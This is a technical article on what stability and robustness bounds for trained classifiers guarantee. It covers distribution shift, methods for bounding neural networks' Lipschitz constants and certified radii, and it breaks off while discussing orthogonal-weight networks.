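# What stability bounds on trained models do and do not guarantee

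## What is held stable, and against which changes

A stability bound is a mathematical limit on how much something about a machine-learning model can change when something else changes by a stated amount. The limit may apply to the model's output for a single input, to the model that training produces, or to the model's average error over many inputs. Interest in such bounds grew after researchers found that neural networks can be very sensitive. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lipschitz Thinking* that, for many trained networks, changes to an image that are too small to see on a display can flip the predicted class. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples.

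The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of "robustness", but it sets no metric or threshold. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, attribute this to the Act's design, which sets general obligations for all AI systems and leaves the technical guidance to separate standards. They also argue that anyone assessing robustness must first specify what has to stay stable and under which changes. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, give a fuller account, in which a robustness statement needs a target (the thing that stays stable), a modifier (the thing that changes), a domain (the range of changes considered) and a tolerance (how far the target may move). If any of these is missing, two people can agree on the statement but mean different things by it.

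Most published bounds cover only modest changes, such as a small change to an input or the loss of one training example. Conditions in use can change far more than that. Freiesleben and Grote mention a model that matched certified ophthalmologists at grading eye scans for diabetic disease during development, but could not grade many of the images taken in clinics in Thailand because the lighting was poor. An operator therefore needs to know which stability guarantees, if any, still hold after conditions have changed.

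### Models, learning algorithms and risk

A trained model is a function that takes a list of numbers as input, such as pixel values or sensor readings, and returns one score for each class. The predicted class is the one with the highest score, and the margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. A learning algorithm is a procedure that takes a set of labelled examples and returns a model. In *Stability and Generalization*, Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) write the algorithm as $A$, the training set as $S$ and the resulting model as $A_S$. The distinction between $A$ and $A_S$ matters because a guarantee about $A_S$ may imply nothing about $A$.

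A norm measures the size of a change to an input. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 3,072 numbers. If every number changes by 0.01, the largest change to any one number, written l-infinity, is 0.01. The Euclidean length of the change, written l2, is 0.01 times the square root of 3,072, or about 0.55. A third measure, l0 (not strictly a norm), counts how many numbers changed, here all 3,072. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, lists these as the usual choices. None of them matches what a person would call a small change, since sliding a detailed picture one pixel to the left can be large by all three. People therefore have to choose definitions of "small" and "perturbation", and the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) states that the results of a robustness analysis depend strictly on those definitions.

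A loss is a number for how bad a prediction is on one example, in the simplest case 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one. The risk of a model $f$ is its expected loss on examples from a distribution $D$:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,\ell(f(x), y)\,]$$

Nobody can compute this directly, because $D$ is unknown. Practitioners instead average the loss over a sample, which gives the empirical risk. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2016) calls the difference between the two the generalization error. The empirical risk on the training sample tends to be too low, because the algorithm chose the model to fit those examples, so developers measure the loss on a separate test set.

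Stability bounds assume that all training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution $D$. Checking this assumption statistically takes vast amounts of data when inputs have many dimensions, and Freiesleben and Grote observe that people mostly justify it with what they know about the domain. The deployment distribution may differ from $D$ and may keep changing. The model's own predictions can change it when people adjust their behaviour in response.

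### One thermometer, three meanings of stability

A cold store has a single thermometer, and its goods spoil above 7 degrees. The learning algorithm has only six examples, with readings of 3, 4 and 6 degrees labelled "safe" and readings of 10, 14 and 15 labelled "too warm". It puts a threshold at 8 degrees, halfway between the warmest "safe" reading and the coolest "too warm" one. For a reading $x$, the model's score is $x - 8$ for "too warm" and $8 - x$ for "safe".

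A small change in this model's input produces only a small change in its output. Each score moves by exactly 1 for every degree the reading moves, so its Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which a function's output can change, is 1. At a reading of 5 degrees, the margin between the scores is 6. It shrinks by 2 for every degree of warming, so the prediction cannot change until the reading has moved by 3 degrees.

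The learning algorithm is much less stable. Deleting the 10-degree example makes 14 the coolest unsafe reading, so the threshold jumps from 8 to 10 and every reading in between gets a new label. The new model is exactly as insensitive to its input as the old one. The instability comes from the procedure, which lets a single example decide where the threshold goes. Putting the threshold halfway between the average safe reading and the average unsafe reading would give 8.7 degrees with all six examples and 9.4 after the same deletion. With thousands of examples in each class, removing one would hardly move this threshold. Bousquet and Elisseeff study this kind of stability, and the strictest form they define, uniform stability, limits the effect of removing any one example from any training set.

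Now the threshold stays at 8 and the weather changes. If every winter reading is 6.5 degrees and every summer reading is 7.5, the model returns "safe" in both seasons. That is always right in winter and always wrong in summer, because the goods spoil above 7. A shift of one degree raises the risk from 0 to 1. The guarantee about input changes still holds, since the prediction at 6.5 degrees provably cannot change within 1.5 degrees, and it did not change. The guarantee does not cover the correct answer, which did change.

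A procedure that ignores its data and always returns the rule "too warm if the second decimal of the reading is odd" is perfectly stable under changes to the training set, but a change of 0.01 degrees flips its predictions. And if the store always runs below 5 degrees or above 12, the deletion that moved the threshold from 8 to 10 does not change the risk. So none of these properties implies another on its own. Theorems connect them only under further assumptions. For instance, Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem, which derives a limit on risk from training-set stability, needs independent examples from one distribution, an assumption that fails in the summer. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, sets separate objectives for the stability of the learning algorithm, the stability of the trained model and the model's robustness in adverse conditions.

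### How much a bound covers

The 3-degree guarantee above applies to one reading, and at 7.9 degrees the same calculation gives a tenth of a degree. *Machine Learning Testing* calls a property at one test input local and a property over all inputs global (the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* instead uses "global" for several input deviations acting in combination). No useful classifier on a continuous range of inputs can have a predicted class that is stable everywhere, because inputs on either side of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close together. Its scores can still satisfy one limit on how fast they change over the whole input space, as the thermometer's do, and Brau and colleagues note that people who call a classifier Lipschitz mean its scores.

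This difference matters when conditions change. A local guarantee computed for a thousand test images covers only those images and their immediate surroundings. With a global limit on how fast the scores can change, an engineer can use the margin at any new input, from any distribution, to compute a local guarantee there. That still guarantees only that the prediction holds steady.

Bounds also differ in whether they cover the worst case or the average case, and the gap between the two is wide in high dimensions. Suppose a score is the sum of the 3,072 picture values from before, each with weight plus or minus one, and every value moves by 0.01. If coin flips decide the directions, the score typically moves by about 0.55. If an adversary picks each direction to match the sign of its weight, the score moves by 30.7, about 55 times as much, although the change to the picture is the same size.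 This is why Brau and colleagues can describe harmful perturbations as easy to compute but rare to meet by chance, unless they are large. Good behaviour under random sensor noise is therefore weak evidence about the worst case, and the worst case may greatly overstate how much the score changes in ordinary use.

Stability to changes in the training data can also be measured on average or in the worst case. Bousquet and Elisseeff's hypothesis stability averages the effect of removing an example over random training sets and random new examples, whereas uniform stability takes the maximum over all of them. Many headline figures for classifiers combine an average with a worst case. A common one is the share of test inputs for which the prediction is correct and no perturbation up to a given size can change it. This is a worst case over perturbations and an average over test inputs. If the distribution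 changes, what was proved about perturbations of a particular input still holds, but the share may be quite different.

An attack tests whether a stability property holds by searching for a counterexample, which is a nearby input with a different predicted class. If the search finds one, the model is not stable at that distance. If it fails, either no counterexample exists or the search missed it, and the failure alone doesn't show which. For one thermometer, a search can step through every reading at fine spacing. For the picture, trying just two settings of each value would take 2 to the power 3,072 attempts.

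Brau and colleagues describe how, in practice, someone proposes a defence and shows that it works against known attacks, and later a stronger attack, sometimes merely a better-tuned one, weakens it. Adversarial training, the best-known defence, has the same limit. It trains the model on the most damaging perturbations that a search can find, and because the search only approximates the worst case, the loss that training reduces is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. The resulting model may well be hard to fool, but its developer cannot say how hard.

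Brau and colleagues define a verifier as a program that takes a model, an input and a distance, and either proves that no change within that distance alters the predicted class or returns "unknown". It is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it also produces a counterexample whenever one exists. Complete verification is NP-complete for ordinary networks built with ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with zero), so the running time of every known method grows explosively in the worst case. Most current methods therefore often return "unknown". Neither that answer nor a failed attack shows whether the prediction is stable.

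A proof gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that changes the prediction, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. In the earlier example, the reading is 5 degrees and the margin is 6. Suppose each score changes by 1 per degree, but an engineer knows only that it changes by at most 2. The margin can then shrink by at most 4 per degree, which proves the prediction stable within 1.5 degrees. An attacker who tries 9 degrees finds that the prediction changes at a distance of 4. The true distance to the threshold is 3 degrees, between the two bounds. For a large network, these bounds are often all that anyone has, and the gap between them measures the uncertainty about the true distance.

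### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ can be split up in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students have learned, sorts shifts by which part of this split changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes while the relation of label to input, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Brightness and contrast are different, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same. Summer at the cold store is also a covariate shift, since the goods spoil above 7 degrees all year round.

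Under label shift, the class frequencies $P(Y)$ change while the distribution of features within each class, $P(X \mid Y)$, stays the same. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the example of preventive measures that lower the rate of an infection without changing how the infection presents. The probability that a patient with a given symptom is infected can still change a lot. If a cough occurs in 80% of infected people and 10% of others, a coughing patient has a 67% probability of infection when 20% of patients are infected, but only 14% when 2% are.

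Concept shift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, the distribution of correct labels for a given input, while $P(X)$ stays the same. If the cold store switches to goods that spoil above 5 degrees, a reading of 6 that used to be safe is now too warm. The thermometer's readings and the model's outputs don't change, so every bound on how the output varies with the input still holds, but the risk goes up. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* calls this perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because a supervised model tries to estimate the relation between input and label, which is what has changed.

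Real shifts seldom fit these definitions neatly. Freiesleben and Grote give the changing symptoms of COVID-19 as an example of label shift. A dry cough and loss of smell were clear signs in 2020 but were less common with the variants of 2022. This is not label shift by the definition above, because the symptoms of the disease, $P(X \mid Y)$, changed, and so did what a given set of symptoms indicates.

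Covariate shift is also hard to distinguish from concept shift when new inputs fall outside the region that the old distribution covered. Suppose the training data contain no reading between 20 and 25 degrees, and a heatwave then produces some. We cannot say whether the correct label for 22 degrees has changed, because the training distribution defines no label there to compare with. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of concept shift, the average gap between the old and new labelling rules, can take arbitrary values for such inputs. Sampling from the two distributions does not resolve this, because the old one yields no labels in that region. An operator who wants to treat the heatwave as a pure covariate shift needs outside knowledge, in this case about when the goods spoil.

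## Bounding how fast a network's output can change

Computing guarantees at new inputs requires a global limit on how fast a classifier's scores can change. That limit was obvious for the thermometer, but finding one for a neural network with millions of weights takes some work, and the limits that are easy to prove are usually far too large to be useful.

### The Lipschitz constant and the product bound

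Suppose a function $f$ and a number $L$ satisfy

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L\,\|x-y\| \quad \text{for all inputs } x \text{ and } y.$$

The smallest such $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of $f$, and any number proved to be at least that large is a Lipschitz bound. Lengths are Euclidean from here on unless another norm is specified. The condition covers every pair of inputs, however far apart, including inputs that never occur in practice, so one steep spot anywhere in the input space makes the constant large.

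*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) starts from Rademacher's theorem. Under this theorem, a Lipschitz function has a derivative almost everywhere, and its Lipschitz constant equals the largest norm of that derivative. For a function with a single output, the constant is the steepest slope. For several outputs, the derivative is a matrix, the Jacobian, and its norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

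A network is a chain of layers, and for a chain there is a simple bound. If $f$ feeds into $g$, applying the definition twice gives

$$\|g(f(x))-g(f(y))\| \le L_g\,\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L_g L_f\,\|x-y\|,$$

so the constant of the whole is at most the product of the constants of the parts. A linear layer computes $Wx+b$. The $b$ cancels when we subtract two outputs, and the most that $W$ can stretch a difference is its largest singular value, $\sigma_{\max}(W)$. Convolutions are linear too. The ReLU never stretches anything, so its constant is 1. For an ordinary feedforward ReLU network with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_K$, the product bound is therefore

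$$L \le \sigma_{\max}(W_1)\,\sigma_{\max}(W_2)\cdots\sigma_{\max}(W_K).$$

This takes little computation, even for large networks, but the usual algorithm approaches each singular value from below, so its output needs a safety margin before it can be used as a proven bound.

Other components have their own constants. In their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) correct the constant for the sigmoid activation from 1, a common figure in earlier work, to 1/4. Over ten sigmoid layers, using 1 inflates the bound by a factor of about a million. They also prove that the constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants. A residual block adds its input to the output of a small sub-network, so its constant is at most 1 plus the sub-network's. Fifty blocks whose sub-networks each have a constant of 0.1 give a product bound of about 117.

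### Why the product bound is loose

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output, with weights

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The largest singular values are 2 and about 2.0025, so the product bound is about 4.0. Multiplying the layers out gives a much tamer function:

$$f(x)=0.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.1x_2)=0.2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+0.2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2).$$

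The network's gradient is longest where both inputs are positive. There it equals (0.2, 0.2), which has length 0.28, so the product bound is 14 times too large.

The product bound is loose here because the first layer stretches most along the first input, and the second layer gives that coordinate hardly any weight. If the second-layer weights were (2, 0.1), the two directions would line up, the true constant would be 4.0, and the same product bound would be almost exact. The bound doesn't change because it depends only on the size of each layer, not on whether their directions line up.

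Scaman and Virmaux show that the product bound is exact only if, at some input, every activation layer maps the strongest output direction of one weight matrix onto the most sensitive input direction of the next. A ReLU layer rarely does this because it can only switch coordinates on or off. For two random directions and a large number of neurons, the best possible on/off pattern gives an overlap of only $1/\pi$, about 0.32. If each weight matrix also has one dominant singular value, every activation layer shrinks the constant by a factor of about $\pi$, so a network with five linear layers and four activation layers has a constant about 97 times smaller than its product bound. This case is idealised, since in trained networks the directions are not independent and the other singular values also matter. The losses still multiply from layer to layer, so the gap between the constant and the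 product bound tends to grow with depth.

### Why exact computation is hard

Computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with just two layers, as Scaman and Virmaux proved. A simple kind of network shows where the difficulty comes from:

$$f(x)=\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}(m_k\cdot x).$$

At almost every input, each neuron is either on or off, and the gradient is the sum of the vectors $m_k$ of the neurons that are on. If these vectors are linearly independent, every on/off pattern occurs somewhere, so the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest sum that any subset of them can form. With 100 neurons there are $2^{100}$ subsets, and whether adding a vector lengthens the sum depends on which vectors are already in it. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time.

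This result concerns the hardest cases, and exact methods do work on tiny networks. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tests an exact solver, LipMIP, on small networks with 16 inputs, using it to compute the Lipschitz constant over a small region around one input. With 32 neurons per hidden layer, LipMIP found the exact constant, 12.13, in 16 seconds. With 64, it was still running after 1,000 seconds, and the best bound it had proved by then was 102.6, looser than the product bound of 33.0 for the same network.

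### Bracketing the constant from both sides

The constant is the largest gradient norm, so the gradient norm at any single point is a lower bound on it. Software computes gradients quickly, so one can evaluate them at many points and keep the largest norm. The true constant lies between that value and a proved upper bound, but only the upper bound can support a guarantee. In the two-neuron example, the gradient has length 0.28 where both inputs are positive, 0.2 where one is, and 0 where neither is. An engineer who sampled only points where neither input is positive would get a lower bound of 0 and could wrongly conclude that the output never changes.

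Scaman and Virmaux computed upper and lower bounds on how fast the outputs of trained networks can change. Some of the networks had two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, small enough to search over a fine grid of inputs. The others were convolutional networks trained on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. For these, they searched by simulated annealing, a form of randomised trial and error.

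| Trained network | Product bound | Largest gradient found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, 4 layers | 33.0 | 6.56 | 5 |
| Two inputs, 5 layers | 134 | 7.10 | 19 |
| Two inputs, 7 layers | 295 | 6.51 | 45 |
| Two inputs, 10 layers | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,126 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 174 | 25.5 | 7 |
| MNIST, 5 layers | 790 | 22.2 | 36 |
| MNIST, 7 layers | 12,141 | 43.6 | 278 |
| MNIST, 10 layers | 4.5 million | 107.8 | about 42,000 |

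For the two-input networks, the grid search comes close to the true constant, so nearly all of the gap comes from the product bound being loose. SeqLip, a refinement from the same paper, searches for the worst on/off pattern between each pair of neighbouring layers. It lowers the bound for the ten-layer network from 19,248 to 2,463, which is still 144 times the grid-search value.

The MNIST figures are harder to interpret because the lower ends are probably too low. On the ten-layer network with two inputs, annealing found a gradient of only 5.8, while the data points gave 10.0 and the grid gave 17.1. If annealing misses by a factor of three in two dimensions, it may miss by far more in 784, where a grid search is infeasible. Ordinary gradient ascent doesn't help either, because the slope of a ReLU network is constant within each piece and doesn't show where a steeper piece lies. For AlexNet,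 an early image classifier, the product bound is about 36 million. Scaman and Virmaux think the true value is probably well below that, but they don't establish how far below.

### Tighter bounds from semidefinite programming

The product bound treats each activation layer as an arbitrary function with constant 1. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, get more out of the fact that each activation acts on one neuron at a time and has a slope between 0 and 1. Their method, LipSDP, compares two inputs and tracks the differences between them through the network. If the input to neuron $i$ differs by $v_i$, its output differs by some $h_i$ between 0 and $v_i$, and so

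$$h_i\,(v_i-h_i)\ge 0.$$

Let $a$ be the difference between the two inputs and $\Delta f$ the difference between the two outputs. To prove that $L$ is a Lipschitz bound, it is enough to find a multiplier $\lambda_i\ge 0$ for every neuron such that

$$L^2\|a\|^2-\|\Delta f\|^2-2\sum_i\lambda_i h_i(v_i-h_i)\ \ge\ 0$$

for all values of $a$ and the $h_i$. The sum is never negative for a real pair of inputs, so $\|\Delta f\|$ can be at most $L\|a\|$. The left side is a quadratic expression, and proving that it never goes below zero amounts to proving that a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalue. Finding the multipliers that allow the smallest $L$ is then a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves in polynomial time.

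For the two-neuron example, the multipliers 0.02 and 8 prove that $L^2=0.08$ is enough. With these values the left side becomes

$$0.08\left(a_1-\tfrac{1}{2}h_1\right)^2+0.08\,(a_2-10h_2)^2+(0.1h_1-2h_2)^2,$$

a sum of squares. The square root of 0.08 is 0.28, so here LipSDP gives the exact constant, where the product bound gave 4.0.

The LipSDP bound isn't always exact, because its matrix condition is sufficient for a Lipschitz bound but not necessary (*Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, 2026). For example, the two-neuron network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The best bound LipSDP can give is 2, because it must also cover the case where both neurons are fully on at once, which never happens in this network.

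The same example casts doubt on the claim by Fazlyab and colleagues that their LipSDP bounds for MNIST classifiers almost coincide with the true constants. They compared the bounds with the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they take to be a lower bound on the true constant. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ that norm is 2, twice the true constant, so it is not always a lower bound for ReLU networks. LipSDP can never return less than this norm, so a result close to it shows only that LipSDP did about as well as it could.

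The paper also contained an error. LipSDP came in three versions, with one multiplier per layer, one per neuron, or additional multipliers for pairs of neurons. Other researchers later found a counterexample in which the version with pairs, which was supposed to be the most accurate, returns a value smaller than the true Lipschitz constant. The additional multipliers rely on inequalities that hold for the values of two neurons but can fail for changes in those values, for instance when both neurons' inputs change while one neuron stays off and the other stays on. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) avoids the problem by using one multiplier per neuron.

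Computation time limits every version of the method. For a single hidden layer of 3,000 neurons, Fazlyab and colleagues needed about 12 minutes with one multiplier per neuron and 8 minutes with one per layer. They also bounded a network of 500 layers and 50,000 hidden neurons in about 12 minutes, but only by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying the pieces' bounds, which reintroduces the looseness of the product bound at every split.

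### Working through the network one layer at a time

The large matrix in LipSDP is mostly zeros, because each layer interacts only with its neighbours. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, used this to split the one large constraint into an equivalent set of smaller ones. Xu and Sivaranjani accept only one setting of this method as valid, since the others depend on the faulty pairwise inequalities. Their own algorithm, in *ECLipsE* (2024), goes further and processes the layers in order, keeping a single matrix that summarises all the earlier layers. At each layer, it chooses the multipliers by solving a small semidefinite program that also involves the next layer's weights, then updates the summary. A faster variant, ECLipsE-Fast, uses one multiplier per layer and computes it from a formula, without optimisation.

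For $n$ layers of $m$ neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani give the computational complexity of LipSDP as order $n^4m^4$, that of ECLipsE as $nm^4$ and that of ECLipsE-Fast as $nm^3$. Doubling the depth therefore multiplies the computation by 16 for LipSDP but only by 2 for the other two. On a random network with 20 layers of 80 neurons, LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron lowered the bound to 76% of the product bound in 303 seconds. ECLipsE reached the same figure in 28 seconds, and ECLipsE-Fast reached 88% in 0.05 seconds. At 100 layers, LipSDP failed to finish within 15 minutes, while ECLipsE reached 56% in 157 seconds and ECLipsE-Fast reached 75% in 0.14 seconds. With 50 layers of 1,000 neurons, only ECLipsE-Fast finished, reaching 91% in 16 seconds.

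So the layer-by-layer methods are nearly as tight as LipSDP, but LipSDP itself improves little on the product bound for these networks. Savings of 10 to 45 per cent are small next to the ratios that Scaman and Virmaux measured, although random networks may behave differently from trained ones. The comparisons also depend on the implementation. In the 2024 experiments, an older method by Combettes and Pesquet gave the tightest bounds on small networks, well below LipSDP's, but in the same authors' 2025 experiments it was looser than nearly every alternative.

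Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, explain part of why ECLipsE-Fast's bound is loose. They show that the product bound and ECLipsE-Fast both correspond to particular choices of multipliers in LipSDP's condition, and that many other choices also have simple formulas. ECLipsE-Fast sets each multiplier without regard to the next layer's weights, so its choice is not optimal in general. In the two-neuron example it yields a bound of 2.84. Syed and Hu's formulas allow a multiplier nearly twice as large, which lowers the bound to 2.1, the smallest possible there with a single multiplier per layer. Another of their formulas gives each neuron its own multiplier, based on sums of matrix entries, and it recovers the exact 0.28 because the first layer's matrix is diagonal. For a general network nobody knows in advance which formula will give the smallest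 bound, so Syed and Hu suggest combining them. They still describe scaling LipSDP to very large networks as an open question.

### Bounds for a small region

A global Lipschitz constant has to cover the network's steepest point. A local Lipschitz constant covers only pairs of inputs within a stated region, so it can be much smaller where the network is much flatter. In the two-neuron example, for all inputs within distance 1 of (3, −3), the first neuron's input stays between 4 and 8, so it is always on, and the second's stays between −0.4 and −0.2, so it is always off. Throughout this region the network computes $0.2x_1$, and its local constant is 0.2.

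The same reasoning works in large networks. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) add it to their layer-by-layer method in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*. At each layer, the program works out the range of inputs each neuron can receive when the network's input is in the region. It uses this to narrow the range of possible slopes, which is usually 0 to 1, and computes the multipliers with the narrower range. They tested random networks of up to 70 layers, with up to 128 neurons per layer. For one with 30 layers, the product bound was about 30 billion, and the gradient at the centre of the region had a norm of 0.0015. As the region shrank, the certified bound fell by many orders of magnitude until it nearly matched the gradient norm, which is a lower bound on the local constant.

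The improvement was smaller on a trained network. For an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers, trained to have small gradients, the product bound was 236. Replacing it with local bounds at 20 test images made the certified radius, the distance within which the predicted class provably stays the same, 6.14 times as large on average. The product bound tends to be less loose for shallow networks, so the earlier gain of many orders of magnitude probably depended more on depth and random weights than on properties of classifiers in general.

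Shi and colleagues take a different route, bound propagation, and measure changes by the largest change to any one coordinate (l-infinity). For a ReLU network the Jacobian is a product of the weight matrices, with a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones between each pair to record which neurons are off and on. Their program first bounds each neuron's input over the region, which settles many of these entries. For the rest it encloses the unknown product between two linear functions and carries the enclosures back through the layers to get an upper bound on the norm of the whole Jacobian. If time allows, it then picks an undecided neuron, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, and repeats. They averaged the results over 100 test images for each network:

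| Trained network | Product bound | Local bound | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 3 layers | 3,257 | 397 | 52 s |
| MNIST, convolutional, 4 layers | 80,240 | 5,459 | 60 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 4 layers | 1.7 million | 18,638 | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 6 layers | 365 million | 1.05 million | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet, convolutional, 4 layers | 1.5 million | 4,557 | 95 s |
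| TinyImageNet, convolutional, 6 layers | 87 million | 25,096 | 137 s |

CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small colour photographs. The improvement over the product bound ranges from a factor of 8 to about 3,500. But a local constant of 1.05 million would still allow a score to change by about 1,000 when every pixel changes by a thousandth, so it guarantees little. Shi and colleagues give no lower estimates for these networks, so it isn't clear how much of the constant reflects real sensitivity rather than a loose bound. They say that residual networks with tens of convolutional layers are still out of reach. Three years later, Xu and Sivaranjani also leave convolutional and residual networks to future work. Attention layers, the main component of language models, need separate treatment.

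### What a single number hides

A Lipschitz constant means little unless the norm is stated. In the two-neuron example, the constant is 0.28 if we measure an input change by its Euclidean length, 0.4 if we use its largest coordinate (the l-infinity norm), and 0.2 if we add up the sizes of the coordinate changes. Fazlyab and colleagues give a rule for converting between norms, but the converted bound can be much looser. Turning a Euclidean bound into an l-infinity bound multiplies it by the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 55 for a picture with 3,072 values. Shi and colleagues converted LipSDP's results this way and advise readers to use the converted values for reference only. The constant also depends on the input's units. The same classifier has a constant 255 times larger if its pixel values run from 0 to 1 than if they run from 0 to 255.

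The constant also gives no information about direction. Where both inputs of the two-neuron network are positive, raising them together changes the output at the maximum rate, while raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves it unchanged. In some applications the sign of a change matters more than its size. Shi and colleagues used their bounds on the Jacobian to check a model that predicts whether a person has a high income. They could prove that the model's confidence always rises with weekly working hours for 98 of 100 people, but could prove the same about age for only 40. When a network has several outputs, a single constant doesn't show how much each one can change. Xu and Sivaranjani's 2025 method can bound the effect of chosen inputs on chosen outputs, which helps when a controller's outputs are different physical quantities.

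A global constant must also cover the worst inputs, where the output can change much faster than at typical ones. In the ten-layer MNIST network, the steepest gradient at any of the data points was 38, the steepest that annealing found anywhere was 108, and the proved bound was 4.5 million. A cold-store model whose score is steep only below −100 degrees would have a large global constant, even though no reading is ever that cold. A local constant can be much smaller because it leaves out such inputs, but it holds only inside its region. When the inputs drift out of that region, the operator has to compute a new one.

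## From a bound to a certificate for one prediction

Dividing a classifier's margin at an input by a Lipschitz bound on its scores, with a small correction, gives a distance from that input within which the predicted class cannot change.

### The certified radius

Let $F$ be a function that returns one score per class, and let $L$ be a Lipschitz bound for it, with Euclidean lengths for both inputs and scores. The classifier picks class $A$ at input $x$, and $B$ is any other class. If the input moves by $\delta$ and the scores move by $\Delta$, the gap between $A$ and $B$ changes by $\Delta_A-\Delta_B$, and

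$$|\Delta_A-\Delta_B|\ \le\ \sqrt2\,\sqrt{\Delta_A^2+\Delta_B^2}\ \le\ \sqrt2\,\|\Delta\|\ \le\ \sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|.$$

The $\sqrt2$ covers the worst case, in which one score falls by exactly as much as the other rises. At $x$ the gap is at least the margin $M(x)$, so no other class can overtake $A$ while the input has moved by less than

$$r(x)=\frac{M(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

This distance is the certified radius. For the thermometer, each of the two scores moves by 1 per degree, so the pair moves by $\sqrt2$ per degree and $L=\sqrt2$. At 5 degrees, the margin is 6 and the formula gives 3 degrees, the exact distance to the threshold. If we measure both inputs and scores by their largest coordinate (l-infinity), Brau and colleagues' theorem has a 2 in place of the formula's $\sqrt2$.

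Once $L$ is known, computing a certificate takes one run of the network. The true distance to the class boundary may be much larger than $r(x)$, because the two are equal only if the gap shrinks at the maximum rate all the way to the boundary. Brau and colleagues describe two-class networks that are designed to have this property and whose score equals the distance to the boundary.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. It is a lower bound on the true share of inputs that are correct and stable within that radius. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, pair it with the share still classified correctly under the known attacks, which is an upper bound on the same quantity.

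### A large margin alone proves nothing

Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 photograph. One is an ordinary 56-layer residual network (ResNet-56) with a margin of 10.2. The other has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of 0.34. The ResNet's margin is 30 times larger, but its prediction changes when the image moves about 0.07 towards the class boundary, which is less than a third of the other network's certified radius. Over that distance, the ResNet's margin must fall by about 146 per unit on average, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 100.

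Margins can also grow without any change in behaviour. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies both the margin and $L$ by 100, so the radius doesn't change. Chiron and colleagues make this point about temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all scores by one number so that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The correction changes the confidence but not any certified radius, so high confidence is not evidence of stability either.

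### Building networks with constant 1

With the product bound of 4.5 million for the ten-layer MNIST network, a margin of 10 gives a radius of less than two millionths. Researchers therefore build networks whose product bound is 1 by design and close to the true constant.

Most of these designs use orthogonal weight matrices, which satisfy $W^\top W=I$. Such a matrix preserves every length, since

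$$\|Wx\|^2=x^\top W^\top Wx=\|x\|^2.$$

An orthogonal layer stretches all directions equally, so the mismatch of directions that loosens the product bound cannot arise between linear layers. ReLU still loosens the bound, so many designs replace it with an activation whose slope is never zero, such as sorting values in pairs or taking the absolute value.

Brau and colleagues sort the methods by where they impose the constraint. Parseval networks add a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the squared size of $W^\top W-I$. A gradient step of the right length on this penalty changes each singular value from $s$ to $s(3-s^2)/2$, so repeated steps take a value of 0.5 to 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. During training, however, the penalty competes with the classification loss, and each update includes only a few penalty steps. The matrices end up close to orthogonal, which is not enough to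 prove that the constant is 1.

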